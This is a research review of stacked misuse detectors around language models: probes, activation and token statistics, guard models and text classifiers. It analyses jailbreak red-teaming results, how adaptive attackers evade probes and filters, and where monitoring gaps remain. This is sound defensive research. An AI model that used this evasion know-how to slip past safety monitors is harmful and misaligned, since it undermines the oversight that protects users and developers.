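Combining a linear probe with a Mahalanobis distance leaves an attacker a smaller region to reach than either detector would alone, but doesn't eliminate it. If either detector can flag an input, the accepted activations are those inside the Mahalanobis ellipsoid and on the probe's harmless side. This region still includes typical harmless activations. It is also convex, so the earlier theoretical result about finding evasions through queries applies to the pair too, with the same reservation that a chatbot's user controls only text.

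### Early ensembles of image defenses

Image researchers tested whether several weak defenses could make a strong one well before developers combined safeguards around language models. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations against attackers with full knowledge of the defenses, and all three failed.

One detector simplified an image in two ways, by reducing its color levels and by smoothing it, and compared the classifier's answers on the different versions. Its designers chose the two methods to cover each other's weaknesses. On handwritten digits, evading the combination took 23% more distortion than evading color reduction alone, but on color photographs it took less distortion than evading color reduction alone.

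Another combination, closer to this report's subject, joined two trained detectors with the density statistic from Carlini and Wagner's study and flagged an image if any of the three fired. Evading all three on color photographs took about 60% more distortion than fooling an unprotected classifier, but He and colleagues judged that the changes were still imperceptible.

They also checked whether images made to evade one detector evaded the others. Images aimed at either trained detector got past the statistic 92% to 96% of the time, while images aimed at the statistic got past the trained detectors only 18% to 21% of the time. Carlini and Wagner had already found that the density statistic did not work on color photographs, so this result does not show that trained detectors are generally stronger. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that combining detectors adds their strengths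 together, but weak evidence about pairing a probe with a statistic that works well alone.

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, replied that a large and varied set of weak defenses could still help. For color photographs, they trained 22 classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation or noise removal. The system averaged the classifiers' outputs or took a majority vote. Against attackers who did not know about the defense, the system usually made fewer errors than two established defenses.

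A fully informed attacker still defeated the majority vote when allowed to change images enough. Under the tightest reported limit on changes, 7.4% of the altered images fooled it, compared with 71.8% under the loosest. Each of the strongest images took 34 seconds to produce, about 170 times as long as with an attack that ignored the defense.

These results show more about how much effort an attack takes than about whether the detectors are secure. For this test, Meng and colleagues also used a fast attack method that He and colleagues had warned could fail where slower methods succeed. When Meng and colleagues added a separate detector on handwritten digits, it caught 89.8% of the images made to fool the vote, but those images had not been designed to evade the added detector.

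### Combining one-class and two-class classifiers

In 2015, Biggio and colleagues designed a system to keep a two-class classifier's accuracy while drawing a closed boundary around legitimate inputs. It ran three classifiers in parallel: a two-class classifier, a one-class classifier fitted to legitimate inputs, and another fitted to malicious ones. A final one-class classifier learned which combinations of the three scores were normal for legitimate inputs and flagged anything else.

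On spam, the combination was about as accurate as the two-class classifier before any attack, and its detection rate fell more slowly as a fully informed attacker changed more words. On PDF malware, it was slightly less accurate without an attack but clearly better than either kind of classifier alone under attack. The attacker could only add keywords to the PDFs, which made the defender's task easier.

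Barni and colleagues later applied the design to altered photographs. It had an AUROC of 0.99 on all three tasks, compared with 1.00 for the two-class classifier alone. None of the images made to evade the two-class classifier got past the combination. When the researchers attacked the combination itself, every image got past it, although the average squared change to the pixels was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large.

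The combination seems to have failed partly because of how the final classifier weighed the scores. Among the images that defeated the combination, only 1%, 20% and 23% on the three tasks also got past the one-class classifier fitted to untouched photographs. The final classifier accepted the rest because the attack had pushed the two-class score far enough toward "untouched" to outweigh the one-class score. Flagging every image that the one-class classifier flagged would have caught at least 77% of the successful attacks on each task, but it would also have added that classifier's false alarms, and Barni and colleagues did not test an attack designed for that rule.

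## What have combined detectors achieved in tests?

Attacks on combined detectors have rarely succeeded in tests, but these results are weak evidence about pairing a trained probe with a training-free statistic. Anthropic combined a probe with a classifier that reads text, and paid attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. In a separate study of seven safeguards around an older open model, an informed attacker succeeded 2% of the time. Nearly all of that protection came from one text classifier, without which the attacker succeeded 57% of the time.

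### How Constitutional Classifiers++ trains its probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The probe and the classifier both learn from labeled examples, so the system contains no training-free statistic.

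The probe takes the activations of all layers as input and gives each token a raw score, z. Its training differs from an ordinary logistic probe's in two ways.

The researchers average the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so a single odd word cannot make a whole exchange look harmful. In deployment, they use a running average that blends each new score into the previous result, which has a similar effect and requires the system to store only one number.

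They also weight the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, because each label describes a complete exchange, while the probe has to judge an exchange that is still in progress. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless words before one turns harmful. Without the weights, training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm for that shared opening.

If z̄ₜ is the smoothed score at token t, the loss for an exchange is:

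loss = Σ wₜ × (cross-entropy at t), where wₜ = e^z̄ₜ / Σ e^z̄

The sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens, so the weights add up to 1. Tokens with high scores get nearly all the weight.

Suppose an exchange has two smoothed scores, −3 at the start and 3 at the end. The weights are 0.2% and 99.8%. If the label is "harmful", the weighted loss is 0.06, because the low score at the start gets almost no weight. If the label is "harmless", the loss is 3.04, because the high, incorrect score at the end gets nearly all the weight. A plain average would give 1.55 in both cases. The weighting therefore lets the probe give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but it heavily penalizes a false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. That suits a system in which one flag can stop the rest of an answer.

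Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information from a model. The probe did worst without smoothing or weighting, better with either one, and best with both. The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe read all layers, and higher in every version that read fewer.

With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, the probe stopped almost as many of these attacks as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and beat a classifier about a third of that size. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is one reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

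### Combining the probe with a text classifier

For an exchange that the probe escalates, the system computes a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is −0.35, so Claude continues despite the probe's positive score. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the final score is 0.10 and the system refuses.

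Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges.

Escalation also sets a minimum for the probe's contribution, because only exchanges with probe scores above the threshold reach the classifier. This limits how much a low probe score can offset a high classifier score.

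The researchers chose to combine these two parts after comparing how detectors ranked the stored attacks. They used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two detectors put all the exchanges in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier was lower than that between two text classifiers of different sizes, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe and the classifier stopped more attacks than either alone, and did better than averaging the two text classifiers.

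The lower correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often both detectors miss the same attack. Rank correlation also depends on how the detectors order the attacks they both catch easily, so they could rank those quite differently and still miss the same few others. The improvement from averaging is better evidence because it is based on the number of attacks that got through. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same attacks they used to report results, so the results somewhat overstate how well every combination works, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

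Both findings also come from a fixed set of attacks, none of them aimed at the combined score.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

The researchers then invited people to attack the complete system and offered up to $35,000 for success. The attackers could send requests to the protected model and see its replies. Their aim was to find a "universal" method that would work on all eight questions about dangerous weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to at least six of the questions. An answer was useful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

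The table compares the final system with three earlier designs. Cost means the extra computing needed, relative to the oldest design.

| Design | Protected model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
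| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack method got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The system refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it but used a small fraction of the computing power.

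The gain in security is less certain than the saving. The final system had 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the pair of text classifiers. At the pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, there would have been a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards as testing went on. The results are consistent with the final system being at least as secure as its predecessors, but they don't show how much security the probe added.

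The number of attempts also makes the test look larger than it was. The attackers made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds. Many were probably small variations on the same idea, so they covered far fewer than 198,000 separate strategies.

The standard for a vulnerability was also strict, requiring useful answers to at least six of the eight questions. If the questions were independent, a method that got a useful answer to each one 30% of the time would meet that standard only about 1% of the time. Such a method could still help someone who cared about a single question, but it would rarely appear in the table.

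Another reason for caution is that a paid program like this can miss universal methods, which work on all eight questions. Participants had earlier found none against the pair of text classifiers, but experts outside the program later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues report no such success against the final system.

Evasion can also make the model less useful, as it did in the tests of obfuscated activations. The researchers measured how two methods that could evade the oldest design affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with the other, and an attacker would look for methods that do less damage.

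The researchers also found that errors in the surrounding software could let attacks through, no matter how good the classifiers were. Such errors can occur in the connections between parts, and a combined system has more of these connections, so testing each part separately isn't enough.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another layer that Anthropic has since added, in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation after each of its replies. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a 1% false positive rate, and 94% of those the classifier rated most urgent. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, not the share of real misuse caught. Since June 2026, the method has exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

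### Seven safeguards and an informed attacker

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) placed a stack of seven safeguards, including both trained probes and training-free statistics, around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak. They repeated the work on Llama-2-7B, which refuses much more often. The attacker tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviors.

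| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Flags prompts with a run of improbable tokens |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Flags prompts whose text looks unusual, without using any model |
| Middle-layer probe | Linear classifier on activations from the middle of the model |
| Early-layer probe | Linear classifier on activations from nearer the input |
| Guard model | Separate language model of 8 billion parameters that checks prompts and answers |
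| Refusal prompt | Standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse |
| Perturbation vote | Runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority |

The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic are training-free. Neither measures how unusual the activations are, so the study doesn't test a Mahalanobis distance. The researchers set the thresholds for these two detectors and both probes to flag 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

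The main attack was an automated search for fluent prompts. The attacker knew each safeguard's rule and threshold and ran a separate search against each one. The researchers ran every search three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard. The next table shows the share of these prompts that each safeguard blocked. It also shows results for harmful requests with one fixed string of gibberish attached and for harmful requests with no disguise.

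| Safeguard | Vicuna: fluent | Vicuna: gibberish | Vicuna: undisguised | Llama-2: fluent | Llama-2: gibberish | Llama-2: undisguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Middle-layer probe | 0% | 22% | 89% | 49% | 93% | 94% |
| Early-layer probe | 0% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 96% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

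On Vicuna, the likelihood filter blocked all the gibberish and the middle-layer probe blocked most undisguised requests, so the two complement each other well against the older attacks. But neither blocked any of the fluent prompts.

The middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary benchmark prompts, but the attack lowered its scores so much that all 300 attacked prompts scored below the threshold. The early-layer probe seems to have learned mostly about topic, since it distinguished two collections of harmless text from each other (AUROC 0.87) better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones (0.64).

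The probe's 49% on Llama-2 overstates its protection, because most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed looked at 48 behaviors for which the attacker found no prompt that evaded the probe. The same attack on an unprotected Llama-2 succeeded on only one of them.

### Three ways to measure shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers have confused three different quantities when they ask whether safeguards fail together.

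| Quantity | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable behaviors | Whether the attacker can get the same behavior past each safeguard, using a prompt designed for that safeguard |
| Failures on the same prompt | Whether one prompt gets past both safeguards |
| Success against the assembled stack | How often an attacker succeeds when all the safeguards run together and the attack targets the whole |

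Results for two safeguards tested separately can differ considerably from results for the pair. Suppose an attacker can obtain a certain behavior with one prompt that evades a filter and another that evades a guard model. Each safeguard, tested alone, fails to prevent the behavior. But if the filter catches the prompt that evades the guard, and the guard catches the prompt that evades the filter, neither prompt gets past the pair. The attacker would need a prompt that evades both, and only a test on the pair can show whether one exists.

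The formula for joint misses applies to failures on the same prompt. Many experiments instead attack each safeguard separately and compare which behaviors got past each one. This shows which behaviors can get past more than one safeguard, possibly with different prompts.

Shared vulnerability is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The researchers ran the search three times on Vicuna with no safeguard and compared which behaviors succeeded in each run, finding an average correlation of 0.620 between runs. Some behaviors are easier to obtain from the model, so repeated attacks tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. The correlation between two safeguards has to exceed that level before anyone can attribute their shared failures to the safeguards.

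None clearly did. Correlations among the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The table lists the pairs made up of probes and training-free statistics, and its last column shows the correlation that remains after accounting for how easily each behavior succeeds on the unprotected model.

| Pair | Correlation | After accounting for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and middle-layer probe | 0.584 | 0.069 |
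| Likelihood filter and early-layer probe | 0.582 | 0.126 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and middle-layer probe | 0.631 | 0.222 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and early-layer probe | 0.610 | 0.234 |
| Both probes | 0.646 | 0.268 |
| Both statistics | 0.604 | 0.169 |
| No safeguard, repeated attacks | 0.620 | – |

The four pairs that mix a probe with a statistic average 0.60, while the two pairs whose detectors are of the same kind average about 0.63. A lower average for the mixed pairs is the hoped-for result, but the typical 95% interval for a single pair is about 0.34 wide, so the difference means little.

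A simpler reason the correlations are so close to 0.620 is that these four safeguards blocked essentially none of the attacks on Vicuna. Attacking the model through any of them was therefore much like attacking it with no safeguard. We can't tell from these figures whether a working probe and a working statistic would fail on the same behaviors.

To test whether the safeguards fail on the same prompts, the researchers collected 800 prompts, 100 from each of the seven searches against a safeguard and 100 from the search against the unprotected model, and ran every safeguard on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none. Their failures had a correlation of 1.000 with each other, but also with having no safeguard, so the correlation is not evidence of a shared weakness. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model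 786.

On Llama-2, the number of prompts a safeguard blocked was a poor guide to how much it helped. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but almost the same attacks succeeded with it as without it, with a correlation of 0.965. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.520, so it stopped many prompts that would otherwise have worked. Most of those prompts came from searches aimed at other safeguards or at none, so this is not evidence that the statistic would withstand an attacker who targeted it.

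### Attacking the assembled stack

To succeed against the assembled stack, an attack had to get past every safeguard and still produce the harmful behavior. The researchers compared the measured attack success rate with a predicted rate, which was the share of behaviors for which every separate attack on the stack's parts had succeeded. The figures below are for Vicuna, which had an attack success rate of 74% without safeguards.

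| Stack | Measured | Predicted from its parts | Best single part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

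Without the guard model, the other six detectors together reduced attack success from 74% to 57%. The best of the six, the perturbation vote, reduced it to 65% alone. The improvement is modest, and the 95% intervals for 57% and 65% overlap. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger detector alone.

The prediction was too optimistic for every stack except the full one, where attacks succeeded too rarely to tell. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the parts, but much of it could come from randomness in the attack search, which doesn't find the same successes each time. Requiring success in several separate runs therefore lowers the total even if no safeguard is working.

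The size of this effect can be estimated from the researchers' own figures. Each attack on the unprotected model succeeds 74% of the time, and the correlation between runs is 0.620. Two runs would therefore both succeed on 0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67% of behaviors, which is almost exactly what the researchers predicted for three of the four pairs. A rough calculation for six runs gives about 50%, close to the 47% predicted for the six-part stack. Most of the protection this method predicts therefore comes from attack runs that would fail by chance even on an unprotected model.

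The practical advice still holds despite this objection. A developer who calculated the attack success rate against the six-part stack from separate tests would have expected 47%, but an attacker who targeted the whole stack succeeded 57% of the time. However, this gap doesn't show that combining the safeguards weakened any of them.

The tests also included no pair of a probe and a training-free statistic, the combination most relevant to this report. Only the larger stacks contained both, alongside other safeguards that contributed more to the results.

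### The guard model and the cost of the other six

The difference between the full stack's 2% attack success rate and the guard model's 3% is too small to distinguish from chance. The other six safeguards greatly increased the number of harmless requests refused.

The researchers measured this on 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in wording or topic, and on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse too much.

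| Protection on Vicuna | Attack success | Similar harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| The other six safeguards | 57% | 82% | Not tested |
| All seven | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |

A developer choosing from this table would almost certainly prefer the guard model alone. Adding six more safeguards more than tripled refusals on the similar harmless prompts but barely changed the attack success rate.

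Separate tests would also have understated this drawback. Of the 100 similar prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone. The full stack refused those 60 and 23 more. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote change how the model answers, and combining them with the other safeguards led to refusals that none had caused alone.

The thresholds also transferred badly. The researchers set the middle-layer probe to flag 1% of ordinary instructions, but it flagged 26% of the similar harmless prompts. These prompts are meant to be difficult, so the 83% figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic and isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on real use.

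The guard model looked much weaker against a second attack, in which a language model wrote the prompts. This attack tested a median of 24 candidate prompts per behavior, compared with 720 for the search.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Success of the search | Success of the language-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation vote | 65% | 19% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
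| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed emphasize that attack success against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%, even with far fewer tries. More worryingly, the language-model attack succeeded 22% of the time on the unprotected model, so the guard model lowered its success by only about three percentage points. The refusal prompt, which had been useless against the search, cut the language-model attack's success from 22% to 7%.

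A developer who had tested only the search would have kept the guard model and discarded the refusal prompt. The two might work well together, since each was strong where the other was weak, but the researchers did not test that pair. They also attacked the stacks only with the search, so the full stack's 2% could be too low for an attacker who can choose another method.

On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless prompt in both collections. Without the guard model, the remaining six safeguards again did no better than the best single one, the refusal prompt. Attacks succeeded 6% of the time against the six, 5% against the refusal prompt alone, and 15% against the unprotected model.

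Some of the smaller differences may come from errors in judging the answers. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and a human reviewer who checked 618 of the more difficult cases often disagreed with it. Using the reviewer's labels raised the measured attack success rate by up to six percentage points. A change of that size could matter for the gap between 57% and 65%, but not for the gap between 3% and 74%.

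### Combinations without an adaptive attacker

Two other studies suggest that different kinds of safeguards do complement each other when nobody is trying to evade the combination.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, examined safeguards for AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as deleting files. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Among 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked, the patterns missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3% did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence would predict that 1.1% got past both, but 5.2% did.

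To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many fully independent layers would give the same joint miss rate:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The patterns and the judge count as about 2.1 layers, and the two judges as about 1.3. Under the stricter definition of a miss, all pairs that combined the patterns with one judge counted as 1.86 to 2.09 layers, and all pairs of judges as 1.22 to 1.44.

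A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to a combination. Expanding the patterns cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter definition, but every group of three judges had already caught the additional cases.

Fixed patterns differ from a statistic computed from activations, but neither is trained on harmful examples, so the result supports combining trained and untrained methods. Yang warns that the result doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the rules and looks for actions that every layer misses. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of harmful actions in an unfamiliar collection.

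Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses against five attacks, which they chose from a set of 19 for their effectiveness. They did not adapt the attacks to the defenses. A token-likelihood filter alone reduced attack success by 19.2%. Adding it to three trained guard models raised their reduction from 94.2% to 95.4%.

That small increase means the remaining attack success fell from 5.8% to 4.6% of the original level, a reduction of about a fifth. The filter therefore stopped roughly the same share of the attacks that got past the guards as it had stopped on its own, as one would expect if the filter and the guards missed attacks nearly independently. Adding the filter also made the model's answers to ordinary requests somewhat less useful. The best combination across several stages reduced attack success by 97.4% and didn't include the filter.

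A similar filter stopped none of the fluent prompts in the seven-safeguard study, so an informed attacker may be able to eliminate this benefit.

### Why the results can all be right

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier complement each other, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found that most of their safeguards added little. These findings are compatible because the studies tested different parts against different attackers and measured different things.

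Both parts of Anthropic's combined detector were strong. Its probe was nearly as good as a fine-tuned language model on stored attacks, and it had to cover only a narrow set of dangerous subjects. The probes on Vicuna each read a single layer and had to cover many kinds of harm. Neither these probes nor the statistics blocked anything once the attacker adapted, so neither had anything to contribute to a combined detector.

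The attackers also had different information. People attacking Claude could see its replies but could not compute the probe's score, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private. The attacker in the seven-safeguard study could check every candidate prompt against the probes and filters before using it. Anthropic's results therefore cover only determined outsiders, so they don't show how the combination would perform against someone with a copy of the model and the probe.

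That difference is especially important because the probe's score determines which exchanges are escalated to the classifier. If an attacker with full access could lower the Claude probe's score as easily as the search lowered the middle-layer probe's score on Vicuna, the exchange would never reach the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this kind of access.

The studies also used different standards of success. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted each harmful behavior separately, while Anthropic counted a high-risk vulnerability only when one method worked on at least six of eight questions. A system could look secure by Anthropic's standard and still let through a noticeable share of individual requests. No study has run both systems against the same attackers and scored them the same way.
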